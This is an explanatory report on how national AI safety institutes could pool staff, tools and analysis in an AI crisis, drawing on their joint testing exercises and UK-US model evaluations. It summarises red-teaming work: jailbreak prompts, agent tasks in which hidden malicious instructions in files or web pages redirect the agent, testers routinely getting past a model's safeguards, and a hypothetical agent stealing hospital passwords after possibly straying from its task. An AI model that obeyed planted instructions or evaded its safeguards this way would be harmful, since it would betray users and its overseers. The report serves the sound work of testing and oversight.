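# Pooling expertise across the international network of AI safety institutes during a crisis

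## The institutes, their network and what a crisis would demand of them

An AI safety institute is a small government body whose technical staff test and study advanced artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments followed with bodies variously called safety institutes, security institutes, centres or offices, all referred to here as "institutes". In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of their institutes or equivalent offices.

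The network was set up to improve the measurement of AI models, not to handle emergencies. Its members compare testing methods and try to agree on good ones. In 2026, AI agents (models that plan and take a series of actions with software tools) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and governments began to prepare for more serious incidents. The institutes hold much of the technical knowledge that ministers would want in a crisis. Whether one institute could draw on another's staff, equipment or analysis depends on the institutes' size, their legal powers and their commitments to one another.

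### What the institutes do and how the network began

Shortly before the launch, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed the network's members for *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It found that their three main jobs were to research AI safety, test models, and guide companies and public bodies. Their tests, called evaluations, are structured checks of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They particularly want pre-deployment testing, in which a developer lets an outside body evaluate a model before release.

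The network came out of a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British and American governments announced their institutes. According to a later account in TIME, they wanted their own technical means of judging the newest models. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. That May, leaders at a summit in Seoul signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. It expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the network at the same summit.

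The network has ten members: the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and Australia. This list differs slightly from the list of countries that signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy signed but take part only through the EU, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). Kenya had not signed and joined in September 2024. The members first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, where the network issued a mission statement describing them as "technical organisations" and promising a new phase of cooperation on AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

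Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues observed that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and thought it better understood as "a gathering of various different entities" than as a body in its own right. CSIS likewise described members as deciding by consensus or by opting in, because they had no other rule. Under this arrangement, no member can commit another's staff or money.

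### Size and legal powers

Recent figures are scarce outside Britain. In late 2024, CSIS estimated that the more established institutes each had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical, and budgets of around $10 million a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) already had a much larger budget, about £50 million a year, and it has grown since. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it has more than 100 technical specialists. The government then promised it a further £120 million in the October 2026 budget package, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

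The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It goes by US CAISI because Canada's institute is also abbreviated CAISI. Table entries dated 2024 come from CSIS and may well be out of date.

| Member | Institute and parent body | Staff | Budget | Power to compel access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute announced by late 2024; parent unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
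| Canada | Canadian institute; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Unknown | C$50 million pledged in April 2024, period unspecified | No regulatory role (2024) |
| European Union | AI Office; European Commission | About 50 expected in its AI safety unit (2024) | Unknown | Yes, under the AI Act |
| France | No institute named by late 2024; two research bodies, LNE and Inria, had announced an evaluation programme | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
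| Japan | Japanese institute; Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unknown | Unknown | No regulatory role (2024) |
| Kenya | No institute announced by late 2024; parent unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Republic of Korea | Korean institute; Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unknown | Unknown | No regulatory role (2024) |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre; Nanyang Technological University | Unknown | Unknown | No regulatory role (2024) |
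| United Kingdom | UK AISI; science department (DSIT), according to its website | More than 100 technical specialists (October 2026) | About £50 million a year (2024); £120 million more announced in October 2026 | None (November 2026) |
| United States | US CAISI; National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Unknown | Unknown; the 2025 budget request sought $47.7 million more for the institute and related work | No regulatory role (2024); works on voluntary standards |

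The parent body listed for the British institute is uncertain. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, but Narayan's October 2026 announcements came from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

Only the EU's AI Office is a regulator. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to it, including its source code, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission holds these powers to enforce European law, and it cannot freely pass on what it learns. Article 78 lets it exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, but this does not cover most of the other institutes because they are not regulators.

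UK AISI is in the opposite position, with a large staff but no right of access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. That goodwill depends partly on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews, and access returned only after 17 days, which is longer than many emergencies would last.

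On 19 October 2026 the UK government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the protection of essential services. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece critical of the plan, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and punish those that refuse. It could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. The powers would belong to the government, and UK AISI would not necessarily exercise them. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as having no power of compulsion.

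The same Bill could make pooling harder. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would restrict information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). That list excludes Japan, Kenya, Korea and Singapore, four of Britain's nine partners in the network. If the restriction applies to model test results, those four could not receive the findings of a British inspection.

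### The new name and the narrower mandate

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would fill the new post of Network Coordinator.

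The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the coordinator's task for 2026 as turning the members' shared learning into more detailed documents on good practice. The role is modest, and neither publication gives Britain authority to assign work to another member. The agreed points concern how to run and report an evaluation well: evaluators should state its objective in advance, make the method repeatable, check transcripts for errors, and allow for differences of language and culture. Members left open what information evaluators should share, since a full account of a method can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

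NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that US CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that US CAISI will keep advocating for US interests there. Such statements are ordinary for a government agency, but this one gives a partner institute little reason to expect American staff to drop their work at its request.

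The network has made no public promise of help in an emergency, either in its founding texts or in later ones. The Seoul Statement comes closest, listing steps that its signatories' cooperation "may include", among them monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, sharing technical resources, and sharing information about models "as appropriate". These would all be useful in a crisis, but the shared resources are for advancing the science of AI safety, and monitoring incidents falls far short of responding to them. A mutual-aid agreement would normally settle who may ask for help, how fast others must answer, who pays and who directs the borrowed people. The Seoul Statement settles none of this, nor do the documents of December 2025 and February 2026, which also omit the line about incidents. Two institutes may still have a private understanding to help each other.

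### What makes a problem a crisis

A crisis here means a problem that needs useful answers within hours or days. The network normally works far more slowly. Its members met in early December 2025, and the list of practices they had agreed came out on 13 February 2026, about ten weeks later. That pace is reasonable for a scientific document, but too slow for a minister who must decide within hours whether to disconnect a system.

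Britain's Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise. Detection may still be slow. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks complained that agent breaches repeatedly come to light months after they occur (quoted in Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). The hours and days available for a response therefore start only when someone notices the incident, and by then the damage may have spread.

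In a hypothetical crisis, an agent built on a commercial model is copying passwords out of hospital networks in four countries. Health ministers want to know by the next morning whether a person is directing it or it has strayed from an innocent task, whether other companies' models would do the same, and whether the developer's proposed fix works. An institute could run the agent in a sealed copy of a hospital network, read the record of its actions line by line, and try to defeat the fix. Each job takes skilled people, and they would all be needed at once.

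Britain has started to make national plans for such cases. Muncaster reports that the digital department, the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI are to develop ways of containing agent incidents, and Narayan has told Parliament about a planned specialist capability for major incidents. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that no single country could deal with the challenges of AI alone, but the international task he gave UK AISI was to help shape technical standards.

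### Three ways of pooling and what each requires

Pooling means using several institutes' resources on one problem, whether by lending staff, sharing infrastructure or splitting the analysis. The aim is surge capacity, the ability to do more skilled work than usual at short notice. This requires security-cleared staff, access to the model, computing power, a secure place to work and authority to act, though the mix differs each time.

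**Lending staff** sends one institute's experts to work at another, which already has the secure rooms, the computers and possibly the model. The obstacles are mostly legal. The host government has to accept a clearance that another country granted, and the developer has to let a foreign official see its unreleased product, which its agreement with the host may not allow. A secondment (a temporary posting to another organisation) leaves time to settle these issues in advance, but in an emergency they would have to be settled overnight.

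Lending staff is also harder for small institutes. An institute with 25 staff would lose 12% of them by lending three, while UK AISI would lose less than 3% of its specialists. Most of the staff who could be spared are therefore probably in London, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching UK AISI's technical staff, which they call its "most critical asset". A cross-border incident would also keep the lending institutes busy at home just when a partner asked for help.

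**Sharing infrastructure** lets institutes share tools without moving staff. The tools can include test software, computing time, a sealed test environment, or a remote connection to a model that another institute is already examining. Software is the easiest to share. Adan and colleagues class it among the things that institutes can share at very low risk, and several national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation framework. An institute that knows the software can repeat a partner's test the same day, provided it can reach the model. To share computing time, institutes must decide whose jobs have to wait and who pays. A remote connection is the most delicate to arrange, since the developer must consent to the new user and both ends must be secure enough to keep dangerous outputs from leaking.

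**Splitting the analysis** gives each institute part of the question. In the hospital case, one team might read the agent's records, another test the fix, and a third try the same task on rival models. The network has practised a planned version of this in joint testing exercises, where several institutes test the same models by an agreed method. Nobody has to travel, and an institute without access to the model can still work on a partner's records if the partner is allowed to share them. Under originator control, whoever provided a piece of information decides who else may see it, so an institute must ask before passing on a developer's data or an intelligence agency's report.

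Adan and colleagues identified this difficulty before the network first met. They warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if the results would be shared with other institutes, and that governments might withhold findings that touch on national security. They suggested that methods for the most sensitive evaluations might be best shared only among institutes with existing intelligence ties and suitable security. Four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so cooperation in a crisis involving classified material could be limited to those four. Someone would also have to divide the work and reconcile the results. Outside researchers have proposed such a crisis role, but no member now holds it.

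Authority to act is the one requirement that pooling cannot meet. Outside the EU, an institute's findings are advice, and only a minister, a regulator or the developer can withdraw a model or cut off an agent. Some institutes are much closer to that decision than others. UK AISI is part of a government department, while Korea's institute belongs to a research organisation and Singapore's to a university, so their findings take longer to reach someone who can give an order.

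## Three joint testing exercises and the guidance that followed

The network's practical work together has consisted mostly of three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages in February 2025 and one on agents in July 2025. Each led up to a scheduled international meeting and aimed more to improve testing methods than to find out whether a particular model was safe. The exercises are still the best public evidence on how fast the institutes can divide up a test and whether scores from different institutes are comparable, both of which would matter in a crisis.

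| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cyber security) | Singapore (data leakage and fraud); UK (cyber security) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; Mistral Large only for cyber security | Two unnamed models in each strand |
| Tasks | Three public question sets | Up to 699 prompts per language; 40 cyber tasks and 13,000 cyber prompts | 156 tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks |
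| Languages | 14, in one of the question sets | 10 | 9, in the leakage and fraud strand |
| Repetitions | Unknown | One per prompt; ten in the cyber strand | One per task; ten in the cyber strand |
| Members recorded as running models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, EU, Australia, France, Korea |
| First results published | 20 November 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

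### The pilot: three teams and one model

In October and November 2024 the British and Singaporean institutes and US CAISI tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes' experts met weekly, recorded their settings and compared scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. One, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems, and another, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see how often a model makes something up. The American team alone ran a third, MMMLU, in fourteen languages and found the model far weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The teams knew the first two benchmarks were too easy to reveal much about a strong model, but they wanted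 practice in running a test together.

Their scores differed from the start. On GSM8K, Singapore's team reported 89.9% correct, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight examples. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long a response it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

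The teams also got different scores on SQuAD2.0, though there was no bug. They measured performance with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and R is recall (how much of the right answer it gives). The Americans got 82.7, the Singaporeans 77.5 and the British 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent time refining detailed instructions. The British gave basic instructions and no examples, and the Singaporeans gave basic instructions and four examples. None of these scores is wrong. The British score shows roughly how the model performs with little help, and the American score shows roughly how it performs after someone has refined the prompt. A minister who received only those two scores would not know that the teams had prompted the model differently.

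The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these findings on 20 November, so the testing, debugging and writing took seven weeks at most. The time the teams spent planning beforehand is unknown.

### Ten languages, and people to check the judge

In the much larger language exercise, members translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models, and a third model labelled each response acceptable or unacceptable. People at the participating institutes then labelled the responses in the languages they knew. Where the human label differed from the third model's, the human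 label was used.

Human annotators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. In every language, the models' results were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results. Defences against jailbreaks were the weakest, and the share of acceptable responses fell to around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model.

The judge model was less reliable than it appears from these averages. It disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge model accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Human annotators also had difficulties. The Canadian team found that one prompt about infringing copyright in *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian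 law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

In the cyber strand, UK AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark. It ran everything ten times, giving 800 samples for Cybench (in two languages) and 130,000 for the French set. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this time the members agreed on prompts and common test software before they started, and that reviewing the results went faster than it had in November.

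Australia's part in the exercises suggests that a government with few testers on its own payroll can find surge capacity elsewhere, at least when it has notice. The government had announced no institute of its own by late 2024, but it fielded a team that independently reran the Mandarin tests. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says the team drew on researchers from the national science agency's data unit, a university and three other organisations.

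The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dated its summary 10 February 2025, 82 days after the pilot's results. The full report followed in June. No start date is public, so 82 days is only a rough estimate of how long the first results took. They would have taken longer if planning overlapped with the pilot.

### Agents, without the Americans

Nine of the ten members took part in the agent exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the results to 17 July 2025, when the members were meeting in Vancouver, a little over five months after the language exercise. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* came out later that year.

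The United States was the missing member. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the American institute helped to lead the pilot, only commented on the cyber analysis in the language exercise, and took no part in the agent exercise. Neither that paper nor the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, gives a reason. The cyber strand still used a version of Cybench that US CAISI had written and published. But the exercise shows that the network can carry on without its American staff, which matters because US CAISI has promised its partners little.

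*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the leakage and fraud strand in detail. Each agent was given a task and a choice of simulated tools, such as email or a file reader. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Singapore's institute ran two models on 156 tasks in nine languages, about 2,800 runs in all. Two other models and human annotators scored the runs, looking at every step the agent had taken as well as its final answer.

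The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These pass rates reflect both unsafe behavior and incompetence. An agent failed an innocent task if it leaked data or could not use the tools, and this inability to use the tools occurred in roughly 30% of the innocent tasks in English. In Farsi, by contrast, the Canadian analysts found that incompetence made agents look safer than they were, because the agents often began a harmful task but failed to finish it. The analysts expect the agents to become more dangerous as their Farsi improves. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is very hard to interpret.

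The judge models' verdicts differed from people's on about 23% and 28% of tasks and were generally too lenient. The larger model's human-judged English pass rate also differs between chapters, at 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French one, perhaps because the two teams treated unscorable runs differently.

In the cyber strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two benchmarks, Cybench and the 79-puzzle Intercode. An agent solves a puzzle by finding a hidden string of text, so scoring needs no judge. Running both models through both benchmarks once, with ten attempts at each puzzle, took 2,380 attempts. The three teams first ran a common baseline and then varied different settings, while colleagues in Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the transcripts. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5%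 of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%.

### How two teams get different scores from one model

A test question passes through several stages before it becomes part of a score, and the exercises exposed differences at nearly all of them.

A team first wraps the question in a prompt. The choice of prompt can affect scores considerably, as it did on SQuAD2.0, where the American and British scores differed by more than nine points. In the agent exercise, however, two alternative prompts made no significant difference to the cyber scores overall.

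The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature setting. If the best candidate scores one point more than the runner-up, the model is about 6.2 times as likely to pick it as the runner-up at a temperature of 0.55, but only 2.4 times as likely at 1.15. A higher temperature therefore produces more varied attempts, and some of them will be worse. On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by 39%.

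Temperature had little effect on Model F, probably because two other settings limited its sampling to the 64 most likely tokens and to those that together made up 95% of the probability. These limits excluded the unlikely tokens that a high temperature would otherwise let in. Model E had no such limits. Two teams could therefore both report a temperature of 1.15 but have run different tests because their other settings differed.

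This finding also shows how a summary can misreport an analysis. Three separate analyses in the body of the report by Seah and colleagues find that the temperature hurt Model E, but the report's key findings and UK AISI's official summary state that Model F's accuracy fell. The summaries are almost certainly wrong. The mistake did little harm in a paper on methods, but in an emergency officials would read the summary first, and a swapped label could lead them to restrict the wrong model.

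Limits on length can make a model fail questions it would have answered correctly, by cutting it off before it reaches its conclusion, as happened in the pilot. Limits can also be harmless. Model E hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes because the agent was repeating itself.

An agent's tools and the surrounding computer system also affect its test results. When the teams took away the tool for running Python code, both models usually worked around this, for instance by starting Python from the command line. But token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a team with a lower token limit would have seen more failures. Faults in the test environment also caused some failures. A typing error in one puzzle, which named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py",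 directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Keyword searches found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's.

Finally, the team has to turn many attempts into one number. If an agent solves a puzzle with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 65%. Two teams could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% from the same transcripts. The higher number is the relevant one for a defender worried about a persistent attacker. The choice would have mattered on Intercode, where, for about half the puzzles, the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

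### Korea and Singapore compare notes

A later test by two members measured the problem directly. In June 2026, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* on 12 office tasks that the Korean and Singaporean institutes had designed together, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds. Both institutes tested the same three models ten times on every task, using the same scoring criteria and judge model, but each built its own test system. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did the task fully correctly and handled all data safely.

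| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are close, but the results for Model B on Singapore's tasks differ by 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, although the runs cover only six tasks. Nearly all of the gap comes from how often the agent finished the job correctly. The institutes' safety results were similar, with Model B handling the data safely in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's.

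Baek and colleagues describe several differences that might explain the gap. In Korea's system the agent had to call a simulated user as a tool, while in Singapore's the agent and the user took turns. Korea also connected its agents to some live services where Singapore used imitations. The two also counted results slightly differently. Singapore stopped 17 runs on the Korean tasks when they reached its step limit and left them out of the percentages. If it had counted them as failures, its score for Model B on those tasks would have been 33.3% instead of 36.4%.

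The three models nevertheless ranked in the same order in both institutes' runs, for both sets of tasks. In a crisis, officials may need to know which of several models is most exposed to a problem, and two institutes with different systems could probably give them the same answer. Officials should be much more careful with a question such as whether a model fails more than half the time, because for Model B on Singapore's tasks, the answer depended on which institute ran the test.

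### The 2026 guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, collects much of what the members had learned. It has no date, but it cites a Singaporean framework of 20 May 2026, so the members finished it at least 18 months after the pilot. They wrote it for outside evaluators who work for companies and governments. It draws heavily on a draft American standard, NIST AI 800-2, and the United States is again among the members listed.

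The guidance deals with the SQuAD2.0 problem by treating scoring and prompting differently. Evaluators should always score different models' outputs by the same criteria, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. A common prompt makes sense for comparing how well that prompt works across models, but it can understate the abilities of a model it does not suit. Evaluators who want to measure a model's best performance should therefore adjust the prompt to that model. To avoid overstating its performance, they should make these adjustments using one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, and report results only from the rest.

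The members also advise evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the sampling settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. The company matters because providers may serve the same model in compressed or misconfigured form. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, since the provider's handling of simultaneous requests can affect them. The members also recommend small trial runs before a full one, and reading transcripts, especially of failed runs, to catch bugs and cheating.

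A crisis team could use some of this guidance immediately. Writing down settings takes minutes and would have saved the pilot teams some investigation. Tuning prompts on a separate set of questions takes longer. The members give no advice on what to drop when time is short, and they call it "an open question" which items evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

The guidance also leaves out the tests an emergency would most likely require. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. The members point to other publications for several of these and may cover them later. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. In the hypothetical hospital case, institutes would be testing an agent and trying to break a fix, and ministers would be waiting to hear what the results meant.

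### How ready the exercises leave the institutes

The exercises gave the institutes useful practice. Staff from several countries have shared code, read one another's logs and settled disagreements about scores. In July 2025 three members ran cyber tests while three others helped to analyse the transcripts, which is close to how institutes might split the analysis of an incident. The members also learned from the first exercise and agreed on prompts and software before the second.

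Speed is the obvious weakness. The pilot, with three teams and one model, took up to seven weeks, and the members had about five months between the language exercise and the agent exercise. Much of that time went to work that might not be needed in an emergency, such as translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Even on a planned timetable, the cyber teams ran short of time. They could try only two alternative prompts because the models took so long to complete the puzzles, and they ran one of their automated transcript scans on only one of the two benchmarks.

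Some institutes also have more experience of running the tests than others. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the main tests. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore's institute ran them. The published record may be incomplete, and the two countries may have preferred other work, but nobody has shown publicly that either could take over a test if the institute in London or Singapore were overwhelmed. The larger institutes would in turn depend on Kenyan colleagues during an incident in Kiswahili, because the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

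The three models that the network has named are all free to download, so no institute had to ask a developer for permission or wait for a partner to share them. The exercises therefore did not test the harder case, in which one institute has access to an unreleased model and the others do not. None of the exercises began with an unexpected problem, an unfamiliar system or a deadline measured in hours.

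The network's experience of testing together is also becoming dated, as Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole network up to October 2026, 15 months after the last. The Korean and Singaporean test shows that pairs of institutes have continued to test together, and working in pairs may be more realistic in a crisis. Two teams that have compared their systems on the same tasks know where their results are likely to differ, and they can start work without first arranging a meeting of ten governments.

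## Staff exchanges and joint model tests between the UK and the US

The British and American institutes are the closest pair in the network. Their governments signed an agreement on staff exchanges and joint testing in April 2024, seven months before the network existed. The institutes have since tested several models together, but neither appears to have published a record of sending staff to the other.

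The American institute published its 2024 reports under its old name, US AISI. By the end of September 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "US CAISI" here refers to the institute under all three names.

### What the governments promised

Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed the memorandum of understanding for their governments. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes planned "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", which they completed that autumn when they tested Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore. They said only that they intended to "explore personnel exchanges between their respective institutes".

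The US Department of Commerce said the institutes would draw on "a collective pool of expertise" by exploring exchanges, and UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* said the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers" and the sharing of model access. The summary of the memorandum is more guarded than these announcements. Under it, the institutes share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", and contracts with developers can seriously limit this sharing.

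In May 2024, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced an office in San Francisco, partly so that its staff could keep working "hand in glove with the US". US CAISI also has an office there. If the British office is still open, some specialists from the two institutes could work side by side without a formal posting.

The two governments returned to the subject in September 2025 with a wider agreement on technology, the Technology Prosperity Deal. The White House's text of the deal, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, drops the word "explore" and lists "exchanging talent between the Institutes" among its aims. The deal is not legally binding, commits no money, and takes effect only alongside substantial progress on a separate trade agreement. The United States suspended it three months later. Free Malaysia Today's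 *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) attributed this to American frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods, and IT Pro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* also mentioned President Trump's dislike of Britain's online safety law. It is unclear whether the governments have revived the deal. The 2024 memorandum probably still stands, since the later text leaves existing agreements alone.

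There is no record of a staff exchange between the two institutes. UK AISI's list of its posts from February 2024 to October 2026 includes partnerships with several governments and companies, but none of the summaries mentions sending staff to the American institute or hosting its staff. Exchanges may have happened without being announced. Institutes have little reason to announce a three-month stay, and US CAISI works closely with intelligence agencies, which seldom publicise their visitors.

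### Two unreleased models in late 2024

The institutes' joint testing has produced much more than their staff exchanges. In autumn 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave both institutes early access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did the same with its o1 model, released on 5 December.

Both teams tested Claude on the same four subjects: biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and safeguards. Within each subject, they ran what US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls "separate but complementary tests". The Americans mostly used public benchmarks, including the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles. The British relied more on their own tests, and 32 of their 47 hacking challenges were private. This division was sensible because a model may have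 seen public questions during training.

The American team found that Claude fell well short of human experts on most of the biology questions. But when it could use software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results. The American team also tested how well Claude could improve other machine-learning models, scoring it on a scale where 100% is the best improvement humans had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best older model. UK AISI found Claude slightly ahead on software engineering, at 66% to 64%, and well ahead on general reasoning, at 47% to 35%. Both teams routinely got past Claude's safeguards.

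The US and UK teams tested a version of o1 that did not have all of the protections OpenAI planned for release and had trouble using tools. Staff first tried the tests on a small set of tasks, read the results by hand and corrected faults before the full run (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Faults remained, so they made more corrections and ran everything again.

The cyber results show what a second team adds. The table compares each new model with the best older model in the same test.

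| Model | Test | New model solved | Best older model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | American, 40 public tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | British, "apprentice" tasks | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | American, 40 public tasks | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | British, "apprentice" tasks | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | British, "technical non-expert" tasks | 79% | 90% |

The two institutes got conflicting results both times. Claude looked slightly worse than its predecessors in the American test and better in the British one, while o1 looked better in the American test and no better, or worse, in the British one. Some of these gaps are tiny, such as the one-puzzle difference out of 40 in Claude's American result. But an official who had seen only one institute's score could have misjudged whether a new model was more capable at hacking, and the second team's results would have been a reason for caution.

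Neither report gives the length of the testing period. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) mention only "a limited period of access" and add that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions. The institutes published their Claude results four weeks after the model's release and their o1 results 13 days after. Those intervals are a poor guide to how long the tests took, since both companies received initial findings before release.

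The o1 report also contains the clearest published case of borrowed staff. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts alongside US CAISI's own specialists. They judged how realistic the tasks were and what the model might be able to do in real work. The visiting experts already worked for the US government, so they needed no visas or foreign clearances.

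### Mostly parallel work, then a joint test in a week

In 2025 the two institutes continued to work on the same companies' models. CyberScoop reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving both institutes access for about a year, and that government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models. It is unclear how much the two teams coordinated.

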